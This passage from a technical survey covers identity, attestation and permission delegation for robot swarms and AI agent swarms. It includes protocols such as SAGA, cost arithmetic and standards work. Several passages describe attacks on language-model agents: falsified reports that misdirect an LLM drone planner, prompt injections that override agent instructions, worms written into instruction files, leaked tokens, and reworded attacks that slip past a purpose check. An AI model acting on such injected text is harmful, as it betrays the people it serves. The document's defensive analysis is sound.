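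A year later, *SANA*, by Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, removed the need to trust intermediate devices. Every device signs its own result, and the devices above it can merge the signatures but cannot change what was signed. The merged signature stays short because only devices with unapproved software add to its length, and the verifier can use it to identify those devices. A simulated check of a million devices took 2.5 seconds. A physically altered device can still misreport its own software, but not that of other devices. According to *ESAU*, by Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), signatures also remain demanding for the weakest devices.

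Hsu and colleagues also describe DARPA, a scheme that looks for absent devices. It relies on an attacker needing time to take a robot apart. Devices regularly send their neighbours a short message called a heartbeat, and if one stops for too long, its neighbours report it. A robot stuck behind a wall presumably looks the same as a stolen one. The time limit therefore has to be longer than an ordinary radio failure but shorter than the time a thief needs to take the robot apart.

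Movement is also a problem for SEDA, because its tree has to stay connected throughout the check. In *PADS* (2018), the devices instead measure themselves at the same moment and exchange results with their neighbours until each has results for the whole swarm, so the verifier can query any of them. In *ERASMUS* (2017), devices measure themselves on a schedule and store the results for a verifier to collect later. The stored results can also expose malware that deleted itself before the verifier arrived.

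An attacker may still infect a device just after it passes the check. Hsu and colleagues reduce this risk by making the check part of setting up a secure connection. A security chip in the device releases the secret needed for the connection only if the software measurement matches the approved one. A cloud service manages the devices and runs the check, but its administrators can't use the devices without the owner's authorisation.

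### Many names from one radio

A robot with approved software may still create identities for robots that don't exist. Certificates could prevent this, but Gil, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks*, consider them hard to maintain when robots often join and leave. They detect false identities from the radio signal instead.

A Wi-Fi signal reaches the receiver directly and by bouncing off walls and furniture. The pattern of directions it arrives from depends on where the sender is. A receiving robot can measure this pattern with two small antennas by spinning in place. If five identities have the same pattern, they probably belong to one robot. The receiver also checks whether the signal comes from the position that the sender claims. Changing the transmission power doesn't help an attacker, because the receiver uses the ratio between its two antennas'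 readings, and a change in power changes both by the same factor.

From these two tests, the receiver gives each identity a score between 0 and 1 and treats anything below 0.5 as fake. Gil and colleagues tried this indoors with one flying robot as the receiver, up to ten genuine ground robots, and an attacker that added two to nine false identities. They compared it with an older method that looks only at signal strength:

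| Attacker's behaviour | Fakes detected | Honest robots flagged | Fakes detected, strength only | Honest robots flagged, strength only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays still | 96.3% | 3.0% | 81.5% | 9.1% |
| Moves | 96.3% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 6.1% |
| Varies its power | 100% | 3.0% | 74.1% | 27.3% |

They then had two flying robots move close to ground robots that needed their service. In an example with two genuine ground robots and six fakes, the unprotected flyers moved towards the fakes. Over 12 runs with different layouts, false identities drew the worst-placed flyer an average of 3.77 metres from its best position. With the scores, that distance was 0.02 metres. In a delivery test, using the scores shortened the flight path from about 42 metres to 12, close to the 11 metres needed to visit only the genuine robots.

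This is a resource test of the kind Douceur described, in which the resource is a physical position. An attacker who wants to make 50 fake robots believable needs 50 transmitters in different places, which cost far more than 50 names.

The method has only been tested on a small scale, against attackers with one antenna each. It works better among walls than in the open. In a chamber that absorbed reflections, an honest robot looked fake when it was less than about three degrees from the attacker. Drones in open air may be closer to that case.

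### Robots that pay to be heard

A genuine robot can also report false measurements, through a fault or on purpose. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) limit the influence of such Byzantine robots with a token economy. The robots keep their accounts on a blockchain, a record they maintain together without a central bookkeeper. A robot must stake tokens to submit a measurement, and loses them if the measurement is too far from what the group accepts. A robot that keeps reporting bad values runs out of tokens, and its reports stop counting.

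The group doesn't have to decide whether the robot is broken or hostile. But the scheme compares each measurement with the others, so if most robots are wrong, it penalizes the few that are right. It also needs some limit on new accounts, because an attacker that received free tokens with every new identity would never run out.

Hsu and colleagues chose not to use a blockchain for attestation because they consider it too expensive for smaller operators. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) describes SCRAPS, a protocol in which a program on a blockchain checks devices' measurements so that nobody has to trust a single verifier.

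### Drones that a language model directs

*Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (Homaei, Emami and colleagues, 2026) simulates three drones that collect data from 20 ground sensors. In each time slot, a language model reads a report on every sensor's waiting data, battery and radio link, and assigns each drone a sensor. Because the model assigns the work, this "swarm" counts as an orchestrated system.

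The attacker falsifies the reports without changing the model's weights or the drones. The false reports make some sensors look urgent and others idle, so the model sends the drones to the wrong places while full sensors lose data.

Homaei and colleagues built five layers of defence:

- The first checks who sent the report, how recent it is, and whether its values are physically possible.
- The second compares the reported radio link and battery with predictions from the drones' positions and earlier visits.
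- The third checks the waiting data. If a sensor had 10 packets and can collect at most 5 per slot, it can't suddenly have 40.
- The fourth corrects schedules that neglect a sensor.
- The fifth keeps a log and, if the system keeps rejecting reports, hands control to a simple program that ignores the suspect data.

Each layer was tested against an attacker that could get past the previous ones. Authentication stops someone who alters reports on the way to the model, but not someone who controls the program that writes them. The second layer can catch that attacker because a drone's position is separate evidence about its radio link. But an attacker who changes only the amount of waiting data can still exaggerate it by up to 20% without triggering the third layer.

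The drones carried out the attacker's exact schedule in 6.6% of time slots without a defence and 0.1% with the detectors. These figures leave out slots in which the attacker misdirected only one or two drones.

The detectors also made the service worse. When the system rejected a report, it used the last accepted one, so the model planned from old information. Compared with no defence, the total number of lost packets rose by 79% with one detector and 74% with the other, which would help an attacker who wanted only to disrupt the data collection. The fourth layer detected no attacks, but by correcting bad schedules it prevented 37.5% of the extra packet loss that the attack caused.

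### What a software check misses in an AI agent

Collective attestation could confirm only which program and model each AI agent runs. The tree would be less useful for agents, since an ordinary computer could check 1,200 of them directly in about a second.

But an agent's behaviour also depends on the text it reads. In the Agent Smith simulation, infected agents ran the same code and model as healthy ones, so they would all have passed the check. The false sensor reports would have passed too if the attacker had altered them on the way to the model.

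The check could cover more than the code. The OpenClaw worm wrote itself into a file of standing instructions, so a hash of that file would have changed. The owner's own edits would change it too, so somebody would have to approve each new version. An agent's current conversation is harder to include. As Ahmadi and colleagues explain, these schemes compare a measurement with a list of expected ones, and nobody can list in advance every conversation that an honest agent might have.

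Ahmadi and colleagues reviewed 40 schemes for checking many devices at once, and nearly all of them measure the memory that holds the program. They found only one that also checks the order in which the program's instructions run, which can reveal an attack that leaves the stored program unchanged. This check would probably still miss a prompt injection, because a language model performs much the same calculations whatever the text tells it to do.

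The radio method applies even less well to AI agents. Hundreds of agents can share one machine, as they apparently did in the Hugging Face attack, so a shared origin doesn't show that they are one agent with many names. An attacker can also rent machines in many places to look like many operators.

For software agents, a security chip could partly substitute for a body. Hsu and colleagues describe a common type with a unique built-in key that its owner can't extract. If a swarm accepted one identity per chip, an attacker who wanted 50 identities would need 50 chips. But a company that runs 300 honest agents on one server would get only one identity for all of them, and other members of the swarm couldn't tell which agent had sent a message.

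## SAGA and the cost of giving every agent an identity

Software agents have no bodies or radio signals to distinguish them, so somebody has to issue each one an identity. A company that runs 300 agents on one server needs 300 identities, and may need 300 more an hour later.

### How many keys a swarm needs

The figures here are arithmetic, not measurements. In the simplest arrangement, every pair of agents shares a secret key. Each of $n$ agents has $n-1$ possible partners, and multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so the group needs $n(n-1)/2$ keys. With certificates, it needs only one per agent:

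| Agents | Shared keys | Certificates | Renewals per second if a certificate lasts an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 10 | 0.003 |
| 1,200 | 719,400 | 1,200 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | about 500 billion | 1,000,000 | 278 |

Adding one agent to a group of 1,200 requires 1,200 new keys if each pair of agents shares a key, but only one new certificate if agents use certificates. A shared key also can't prove which of its two holders wrote a message, because both can compute the same authentication code.

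Agents with certificates still have to check the signature on every message. If 1,200 agents each read all 70,000 messages on a board like the one in the Hugging Face attack, they make 84 million checks in total. At 5,000 checks a second, a computer would need 14 seconds to do each agent's checks. An ordinary computer can also easily sign 278 certificates a second.

Giving every agent an identity therefore takes little computing. Most of the work comes before the authority signs anything, when it has to find out whose agent it is. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this and measures its overhead. Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, who worked on SAGA, also worked on the attacks on hop-by-hop systems.

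### Registering an owner and an agent

SAGA relies on a central service called the Provider, which keeps a register of users and their agents. Suppose Dana works for one of the suppliers and wants an agent that answers questions about its contracts. She creates a key pair and gets a certificate for it from an outside certificate authority. Then she opens an account with the Provider under her email address, and an outside identity service confirms that she is a real person.

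Syros and colleagues suggest doing this check with OpenID Connect, the standard that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. Such a login normally shows only that somebody controls the account, so the protection depends on how carefully the identity service checks who people are.

Dana next registers her agent under a name such as "dana@supplier.com:contract_agent". Her software creates three kinds of key pair for it:

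- A connection key, with a certificate, for TLS, the encryption that secure websites use.
- A long-term access key, which the agent uses when it contacts others.
- A batch of one-time keys, each of which lets another agent make contact once.

She signs the public one-time keys and a record of the agent's device, network address and other public keys. The Provider checks her signatures, makes sure no other agent has the same name or address, and signs the record too. It stores only the public keys, and the private keys stay with the agent.

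Dana also writes contact rules, which set who may contact her agent and how many one-time keys each caller may have. In an example from the paper, a calendar agent matches three rules. One covers only that agent and allows 15 keys, another covers any calendar agent at the same company and allows 10, and the broadest covers any agent at the company and allows 25. The Provider applies the most specific rule, so this agent gets 15.

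### From first contact to an accepted request

Suppose agent 7, one of the company's ten contract readers, finds a page missing from contract 57 and needs to request it from Dana's agent. Agent 7 has an owner and its own registration.

1. Agent 7 connects to the Provider and asks to contact Dana's agent.
2. The Provider looks up Dana's rules. If they allow agent 7 and it has keys left, the Provider sends it the address, certificates and public access key of Dana's agent, along with one public one-time key. It then reduces agent 7's allowance by one.
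3. Agent 7 checks Dana's signatures, which would fail if the Provider had changed the address or swapped a key.
4. Agent 7 connects directly to Dana's agent, and each checks the other's certificate.
5. Agent 7 sends the one-time key and its own registration record with the Provider's signature. Dana's agent checks both.
6. The two agents compute a secret that only they know.
7. Dana's agent writes a token that contains a random number, the time of issue, an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and agent 7's public access key. It encrypts the token with the secret and sends it to agent 7.
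8. Agent 7 attaches the token to each request. Dana's agent checks that it issued the token to agent 7, that the token hasn't expired and that some requests remain.

Step 6 uses a method called Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which is easiest to follow with small numbers. Both agents start from the public numbers 5 and 23. The private half of the one-time key is 6, and agent 7's private access key is 15. The public halves are the remainders when $5^6$ and $5^{15}$ are divided by 23, which are 8 and 19. Each agent raises the other's public number to the power of its own private number and takes the remainder again:

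$$19^{6} \bmod 23 \;=\; 8^{15} \bmod 23 \;=\; 2$$

Both arrive at 2 without sending it. An eavesdropper who sees 5, 23, 8 and 19 could find the private numbers by trying every possibility, but SAGA uses a version with keys so large that nobody knows a practical way to find them.

SAGA's token contains agent 7's access key, so it isn't a bearer token. If agent 7 posted it on a public board, as one of the OpenAI agents did with Hugging Face's tokens, another agent that tried to use it without agent 7's private keys would fail the check in step 8.

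### A hostile agent with a valid token

Syros and colleagues tested the system against eight kinds of hostile agent. It rejected an agent without a certificate, one with an expired token, one that presented another agent's token, and one that the contact rules didn't allow. It also rejected an agent that tried to register copies of itself, since only users can register agents.

The eighth attacker had a valid token, and its requests went through until the token ran out. In the slides of a 2026 conference talk, also titled *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026) count all eight attacks as mitigated, which is fair only if limiting the damage counts as mitigation. Suppose a hostile website takes over agent 7, Dana's rules allow it 15 one-time keys, and each token is good for 10 requests. Agent 7 can then send her agent 150 requests unless she notices and blocks it first.

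Syros and colleagues also claim that contact limits prevent a widespread "outbreak" of malicious messages, but they didn't test an outbreak. A limit would stop one if each infected agent infected fewer than one other on average before it ran out of contacts. An agent that may contact ten others once each could still infect all ten, since one message can be enough. The slides list prompt injection among the problems that SAGA doesn't try to solve. In their study of hop-by-hop systems, Laws and colleagues similarly say that SAGA and designs like it certify agents but don't deal with an authorised agent that misbehaves.

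SAGA also offers only limited protection against Sybil attacks, because one verified person can own many agents, each with a unique registered name. Each name begins with the owner's address, so a group that gives each owner one vote could tell which agents share an owner.

### Measured cost, with a few agents

Syros and colleagues ran the protocol with real agents on three small tasks. They placed the two communicating agents in Asia and Europe and the Provider on the west coast of the United States, with tokens good for ten requests. The table gives the time for each task in seconds:

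| Task | Model | Time for the model's work | Network delay | Time added by SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule a meeting | GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0 | 0.8 | 0.165 |
| File an expense report | GPT-4.1 | 26.9 | 1.3 | 0.165 |
| Write a blog post | Qwen-2.5 | 363.6 | 1.3 | 0.165 |

SAGA's largest addition to the total time was 0.6%, on the expense report. The paper attributes this figure to the meeting, but the added share there was about 0.3%. These models date from 2024 and 2025. If a newer model did its part of the expense report ten times as fast, SAGA's share would rise to about 4%.

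Most of the added time is the trip to the Provider. If an agent sends $m$ requests and each token covers $Q$ of them, the total delay is

$$(\text{round trip to the Provider} + \text{computing time}) \times \lceil m/Q \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The computing takes about 7 milliseconds. With a round trip of 150 milliseconds, 100 requests cost 15.7 seconds if every request needs a new token, 1.6 seconds if a token covers ten, and 0.3 seconds if it covers fifty. The saving has a price, because a thief who takes over the agent also gets up to fifty requests before the next check.

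The Provider took 213 milliseconds to register an agent and 1.5 milliseconds to answer a request for contact. If it registered agents one at a time, 1,200 agents would take just over four minutes and a million would take 59 hours. Registering a million agents afresh every hour would require about 59 registration processes running constantly in parallel.

### Two hundred and seventy million agents, on paper

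None of these tasks involved a swarm. For larger numbers of agents, the conference slides report a capacity of about 270 million. The researchers divided the Provider's registers among seven groups of servers on Amazon's cloud, each of which kept five copies of its data.

The slides give a rate of roughly 100,000 to 200,000 requests a minute for key operations, and a capacity of 270 million agents with tokens that last 24 hours. The researchers did not run that many agents. A service that handles 187,500 requests a minute handles 270 million in a day, so the capacity figure appears to assume that each agent needs one new token a day. If each agent needed a new token every hour instead, the capacity would fall to about 11 million agents. If every agent talked to 20 others and needed a token for each, 24-hour tokens would support 13.5 million agents.

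Each SAGA token belongs to one caller and one receiver, so SAGA has the same problem as shared keys. If every agent in a group of 1,200 wants to contact every other, the Provider has to handle 1,438,800 requests, which takes about eight minutes at 187,500 requests a minute. At the same rate, a million agents would take about ten years.

Few swarms need all of those links. The group could register its shared board as a single receiving agent, and 1,200 agents would then need 1,200 tokens.

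### If the Provider crashes or lies

The Provider never sees the messages agents exchange, but it does see which agents ask to contact which others. It doesn't assign work, so a swarm that uses SAGA is still a swarm, though it depends on a central gatekeeper.

If the Provider crashes, agents with valid tokens can carry on because they talk to each other directly, but they can't make new contacts. Most conversations would stop about a minute after the crash if tokens last a minute. With 24-hour tokens, they could continue all day, but a thief with stolen keys could also keep talking to other agents for that long. The usual remedy is to run several copies of the Provider, and three copies can survive the loss of one.

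Keeping copies of the Provider in case of crashes doesn't protect against a Provider that gives false information. Syros and colleagues assume that the Provider follows the protocol, although it may inspect the data it handles. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, two of them from the SAGA team, drop this assumption in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) and carry out several attacks from inside the Provider.

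A hostile Provider can register users without checking that they are real people, which lets in owners whom nobody can trace. It can tell Dana that it has deactivated her agent and leave the agent active. It can give one-time keys to callers her rules forbid and withhold them from callers her rules allow. It can record a new user's details wrongly. Since SAGA allows only one account per person, that user might stay locked out even after someone repairs the Provider.

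Dana's own signatures limit some of this, because the Provider can't sign for her and so can't invent a new address for her agent. But that holds only if the certificate authority is independent. In the test version of SAGA, the authority was part of the Provider, so an intruder in the Provider might also have been able to issue a false certificate in Dana's name.

Laws and colleagues compare three defences with ordinary SAGA on the most common kind of request:

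| Defence | How it works | Requests handled, compared with SAGA | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantine agreement | Copies of the Provider have to agree on every request | About 1% | Any copy can still leak private data |
| Monitoring | The cloud operator compares requests with changes in the database | About 95% | Somebody has to protect the logs, and harm can occur before detection |
| Auditing | Users make test requests to which they know the right answer | About 85% | The Provider may behave well towards the testers |

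Byzantine agreement is slow because it takes many messages, and each extra copy is another place where an insider could steal email addresses. Laws and colleagues also propose a mixed system that uses Byzantine agreement only for the most sensitive agents. The mixed system took at least twice as long to answer as ordinary SAGA.

Auditing can detect frequent misbehaviour quickly. An auditor might register two agents whose rules forbid contact, for example, and see whether the Provider connects them. Suppose the auditor makes $m$ checks every $\delta$ seconds, the Provider cheats on a share $\alpha$ of requests, and a check catches any cheating it meets with probability $q$. The expected time to detection is

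$$\frac{\delta}{1-(1-\alpha q)^m}$$

Laws and colleagues use four checks every 15 seconds and assume that every check works, so $q = 1$. A Provider that cheats on 10% of requests would then go undetected for about 44 seconds on average, one that cheats on 1% for about six minutes, and one that cheats on 0.1% for about an hour.

The formula assumes that the Provider treats auditors like everyone else. An attacker who only wants to keep Dana's agent from being deactivated can serve every other user honestly. A stranger's test accounts would never encounter the attack, however often they checked. Dana would have to test her own agent, for instance by deactivating it and then asking a friend to contact it.

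### Who vouches for an agent in other designs

SAGA is a research system. Most designs that companies use or standards bodies are developing cover a smaller part of the problem, and they differ mainly in who vouches for the agent.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives identities to programs inside an organisation. A local service checks which program is running and on which machine, then issues a short-lived certificate with a name such as "spiffe://company.example/contract-reader". The program never has to store a password. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends SPIFFE for agents inside companies. It also recommends OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account.

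A supplier's agent can check a SPIFFE certificate only if the supplier has the company's root keys and trusts them. If 50 companies all want to recognise one another's agents, each has to obtain and maintain the root keys of the other 49, which makes 2,450 sets in total. That total depends only on the number of companies, so it is the same whether each company has ten agents or 20,000.

WIMSE, or Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments, is a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. It aims to carry a program's identity through a series of services on different systems, so that each service can check who is calling. NIST describes it as an emerging standard that builds on SPIFFE and OAuth. It can make credentials from different systems compatible, but each receiver still has to decide whose credentials to accept.

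Google's A2A protocol lets agents from different companies find and call each other. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, address, skills and ways to log in, and the publisher can sign the file. Another agent can download the card and check the signature with the publisher's public key, which it must get from a source it already trusts. The check reveals whether anyone has altered the card, but not whether the agent has the skills listed. Syros and colleagues criticise A2A for having no central register and no way to enforce rules about who may contact an agent. They have since adapted SAGA to carry A2A messages and protect Agent Cards.

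Decentralised identifiers, or DIDs, are a World Wide Web Consortium standard. An agent's owner creates an identifier without anyone's permission and publishes a document with the agent's public keys. A stranger looks up the document and checks that the agent has a matching private key. Nobody has yet vouched for the agent, and an attacker can create a thousand identifiers as easily as one. The owner therefore needs signed statements from others, such as an employer's statement that the agent works for it, and the stranger has to decide whether to trust whoever signed them.

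An agent name registry turns an agent's name into its address and public key, much as the internet's Domain Name System turns a website's name into a network address. SAGA's Provider is a registry of this kind, with contact rules added.

| Design | Who vouches for the agent | How a stranger checks | Likely bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA | The owner and the Provider | Checks both signatures and the certificate | Verifying owners, and one service that handles every first contact |
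| SPIFFE | The organisation that runs the agent | Uses that organisation's root keys | Agreements between organisations |
| WIMSE | The issuer in the agent's home system | Checks the credential and proof of the private key | Deciding which issuers to accept |
| Signed Agent Card | Whoever signs the card | Uses the signer's public key | Finding the right key |
| Decentralised identifier | Nobody, until others add signed statements | Looks up the key, then checks the statements | Judging who made the statements |
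| Name registry | The registry or its certificate authority | Looks up the name | Checking applicants, and trusting the registry |

In every row, the decision about trust is the hard step to speed up. Computers can sign and look up certificates in milliseconds, but a company may take weeks to decide whether to accept a supplier's root keys. In *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) argue that agents of different organisations can't readily verify one another without a shared source of trust. Verification is harder still in a temporary team, whose members may never have dealt with each other and may not have time for such a decision. Ko and colleagues urge the field to hold off on large-scale deployment until it has solutions.

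### Model, running copy, task or owner

A certificate needs a subject, and for a person the choice is obvious. For an AI agent there are at least four candidates:

| What carries the identity | What it is good for | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Finding every agent that shares a known weakness | Thousands of unrelated agents may run on GPT-6.1-Sol |
| The running copy | Isolating one infected agent | Each copy may exist for only seconds |
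| The task | Limiting access to what the job needs | Several agents may work on the same task |
| The owner | Holding somebody responsible, or giving each owner one vote | One owner may have hundreds of agents, only one of them infected |

Names based on tasks caused some of the mix-ups among the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It makes most sense to give each running copy of an agent its own key and to name its owner, task and model in its certificate. NIST's post recommends part of this, calling for every agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. It also warns against the common habit of giving an agent its user's password, because the record then can't show which of them acted. Syros and colleagues mention a proposal by Chan and colleagues to go further and link an agent's identity to its context window, the text it is currently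 working from. This would help distinguish an infected copy from healthy ones that run the same program.

Most identity systems for software treat copies of a program as interchangeable. Under SPIFFE, identical copies usually get the same name, which suits web servers because it doesn't matter which one answers. But copies of an agent differ once they have read different documents. If one of them opens the poisoned contract 43, the others need a name that identifies only that copy.

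Giving each copy of an agent its own name is hard to manage when the copies are short-lived. Suppose a swarm always has 1,200 agents, and each runs for 30 seconds and is then replaced. The swarm needs 40 new certificates a second, or 144,000 an hour. If each certificate lasts an hour, 144,000 are valid at any moment, and more than 99% of them belong to agents that no longer exist. An attacker who finds an old private key in a log could use it until its certificate expires. With two-minute certificates, only 4,800 would be valid at once, but any agent that ran for longer would have to keep renewing its certificate.

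NIST says that developers often use short-lived agents, but that not all developers realise the credentials should be short-lived too. Many give the agent a fixed key that works for months, because this is the fastest way to get a prototype running.

Having people approve each agent doesn't scale to such a swarm either. SAGA lets only users register agents, so that an agent can't fill the register with copies of itself. If each approval took five seconds, approving 40 new agents a second would take 200 people. They would probably stop reading what they approved, a problem that NIST calls consent fatigue. An owner could let a program approve the agents instead, but anyone who took over that program could create as many agents as they liked.

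SAGA's other option is for the copies to share their parent's name and keys. The copies can then do no more than the parent could, which limits the harm. But Dana can't block one infected copy of agent 7 without blocking them all, and a valid signature no longer shows which copy wrote a message.

Group votes have the same problem. Yang and colleagues point out that when a system creates agents as it runs, the hostile share of the group can change. A guarantee that holds only while fewer than one third of members are hostile is of little use until the group has decided who counts as a member and whether a new copy inherits its parent's standing.

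### The standards in late 2026

NIST has not yet written a standard for agent identity. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and asked for comments by 2 April. The paper proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk by one of the paper's authors.

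The project belongs to NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). In November its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), still described the project as a possibility. The centre had released a summary of the comments and opened an online collection of resources, but it had not drafted a project description and was still asking whether a demonstration would be the best approach. It now plans to publish material and take comments continuously, without a fixed deadline.

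NIST has moved faster on tokens, with a draft report on how to protect them. In its blog post, NIST stresses that companies don't need to wait for new standards. They can already use short-lived tokens that cover one narrow purpose and work with only one service. They can also use Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, an existing method that ties a token to a private key much as SAGA does.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has also worked on permissions. Its AuthZEN specification, which NIST's post cites, gives programs a standard way to check with a separate service whether an action is allowed. An agent would still need an identity from somewhere else before that service could decide.

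Methods for identifying agents that belong to private individuals are less developed. NIST says a company may struggle to tell such an agent from its owner, especially if the owner has given it a password. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind many password-free logins, is looking for ways to give agents credentials tied to a user's identity, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

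Swarms whose agents have many separate owners get less attention than agents inside a single company. A commenter using the name astral100 (2026) told NIST that its concept paper focuses on companies' own systems, and asked the agency to include decentralised identifiers for open networks. These would let agents join a swarm without a central registry, though the other members would still have to decide which newcomers to believe.

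## Passing on and withdrawing permission when agents create agents

A calendar service can use an agent's certificate to identify the agent making a request, but the certificate doesn't show what that agent may read or who gave it permission. Both are harder to determine when an agent that has permission creates other agents to help it. In this section, "delegation" means passing on a permission, not a task.

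### One calendar and thirteen agents

Suppose Sam lets an agent read nine weeks of his calendar to find a date for a long meeting. The agent creates three helpers, and each helper creates three more. That makes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 agents. At the same rate, a fourth level would bring the total to 40, and a seventh would bring it to 1,093.

The easiest arrangement is for all 13 agents to share one bearer token. Each of them can then read all nine weeks, even if its job covers only one. The service's log shows the same token for every request, so if the token leaks, Sam can't tell which agent leaked it. Cancelling the token also stops all 13 agents.

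Sam's agent could instead give each helper a narrower token that expires sooner:

| Level | Tokens | What each token covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam's agent | 1 | Nine weeks | 60 minutes |
| Helpers | 3 | Three weeks | 20 minutes |
| Helpers' helpers | 9 | One week | 5 minutes |

Someone who steals one of the nine lowest tokens can read only one week, for at most five minutes. If a helper misbehaves, Sam can cancel its token and the three below it while the other nine agents keep working. This arrangement requires issuing and tracking 13 credentials instead of one.

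Narrow tokens limit what each agent can do alone. If the nine lowest agents post their tokens on a shared board, as the OpenAI agents did with Hugging Face's tokens, any reader can combine them to access all nine weeks. Tying each token to its holder's private key prevents this, but the agents can still post the appointments.

*AgentCap* (2026) gives exact rules for passing on a token. The child's token has to allow the same action on the same resource as the parent's, and

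$$b' \le b, \qquad e' \le e, \qquad d' < d$$

where $b$ is the number of calls allowed, $e$ the expiry time and $d$ the number of times an agent may still pass the permission on. The letters with a mark belong to the child. If Sam's agent starts with $d = 2$, its helpers have 1 and their helpers have 0, so the chain ends there.

These rules compare each child only with its parent. If Sam's agent may make 90 calls, each of its 12 descendants could also receive a limit of 90, allowing 1,170 calls in all unless the system also checks the total. The rules also require the resource to stay the same, so a parent with permission for nine weeks can't pass on permission for only three of them.

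### From one user's consent to a chain of agents

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) uses "authenticated delegation" to mean that a service can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person granted the permission the agent is using. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token links them and records the limits of the agent's permission. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect.

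The service enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the agent following written instructions. A user could paste a credit card number into an agent's prompt and tell it to stay within budget, but a prompt injection could make the agent ignore that instruction. South and colleagues propose that the booking site store the card and refuse any purchase above the spending limit. A token can also include what an agent can't do. In another of their examples, a text-only agent logs in to a medical portal as if it were a doctor, and nobody notices that it has skipped a specialist's video. If its token had included this limitation, the portal could have asked a human to review the video.

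OAuth works less well for Sam's helpers. It was designed for a user and an app, and *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that OAuth can't efficiently handle agents that pass permissions to other agents. According to *AI Identity* (2026), developers who use OAuth unchanged tend to let the agent reuse its user's token or give it a fixed key with broad rights.

An extension called OAuth token exchange, published in 2020, fills part of the gap. A helper can exchange its parent's token at the authorisation server for one of its own. The new token can record that the helper acts for Sam's agent, which acts for Sam. Each of Sam's 12 helpers would need its own exchange. But as *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) explains, the standard leaves each service to decide what to do with this information. The service also still receives a bearer token.

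### Two designs that record more of the chain

JWT stands for JSON Web Token, a common format for signed tokens. Goswami's tokens also contain the task, the current step, the chain of agents that led to the request, and a hash of the agent's prompt template, tools and settings. A small program inside the agent's software computes this hash whenever the agent needs a token. The authorisation server compares it with the hash the developer registered in advance, and checks that the step belongs to an approved task. The service that receives the request checks the server's signature and a second signature made with the agent's private key, so a stolen token doesn't work by itself.

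This design works better for agents that a developer planned than for agents that another agent creates on the spot. Every agent must register before it runs, and again whenever its prompt template, tools or settings change. The server also rejects duplicate hashes, so three helpers with identical instructions couldn't register separately. Like the software checks on robot swarms, the hash doesn't cover the text an agent reads while it runs. Goswami proposes rules for telling prompt injections from legitimate changes, but hasn't yet tested them in a range of real situations.

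His prototype had four agents that find and repair vulnerable software. The paper reports that the prototype blocked every threat request and added less than two milliseconds of delay, but leaves the full results to a later publication. Goswami (2026) submitted an updated design, *Secure Intent Protocol*, to the IETF in June as an Internet-Draft, which is a working document, not a standard. The draft expires in December.

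In *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026), one central service issues the tokens. Each token names who gives the permission and who receives it, and records the permitted actions, the purpose, the rules that apply, an expiry time and the hash of the parent's token. The service signs a new token only if the parent's token permits all the same actions. An investigator can follow the hashes back to the person who started the chain. This record is similar to the one Laws and colleagues designed for hop-by-hop tasks, but it tracks permissions. A separate program compares every request with the list of permitted calls.

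On an ordinary computer, checking one step took about 20 milliseconds, most of it spent running a small language model to check whether the new task fits the original purpose. At that speed, checking the permissions for Sam's 12 helpers would take about a quarter of a second. Checking a request against the list took 0.45 milliseconds.

The system blocked all 150 attacks in Patil's benchmark without blocking any of the 366 legitimate requests. But he designed both the defence and the benchmark, and acknowledges that he built the attacks so that one of the system's checks could catch them. In a harder test, the purpose check missed 20 of 23 carefully reworded attacks. The other checks still limited what those attackers could do, but can't stop an agent from misusing a call its token permits.

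| Design | What the token records | Who checks it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated delegation (South and colleagues) | User, agent, permissions and limits | The service that receives the request | A design with worked examples |
| OAuth token exchange | Who acts for whom | The authorisation server, then each service by its own rules | A published standard |
| Agentic JWT (Goswami) | Task, step, chain of agents, hash of the agent's setup | The authorisation server and the receiving service | A four-agent prototype, with full results still to come |
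| SentinelAgent (Patil) | Giver, receiver, actions, purpose, rules, parent's hash | A central service and a program that filters requests | 516 scenarios, all written by the designer |

When *AI Identity* appeared in April 2026, no widely used token format carried a delegation chain that a stranger could verify. Longer chains also make tokens longer. *AIP* (2026) criticises an existing format, UCAN, for nesting tokens inside one another, which makes their size grow with the square of the chain's length.

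### What a created agent inherits

A narrow token does little to limit a new agent that also receives everything else its parent had. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three command-line coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI). In all 45 runs, a created agent could write files outside its working folder exactly when its parent could.

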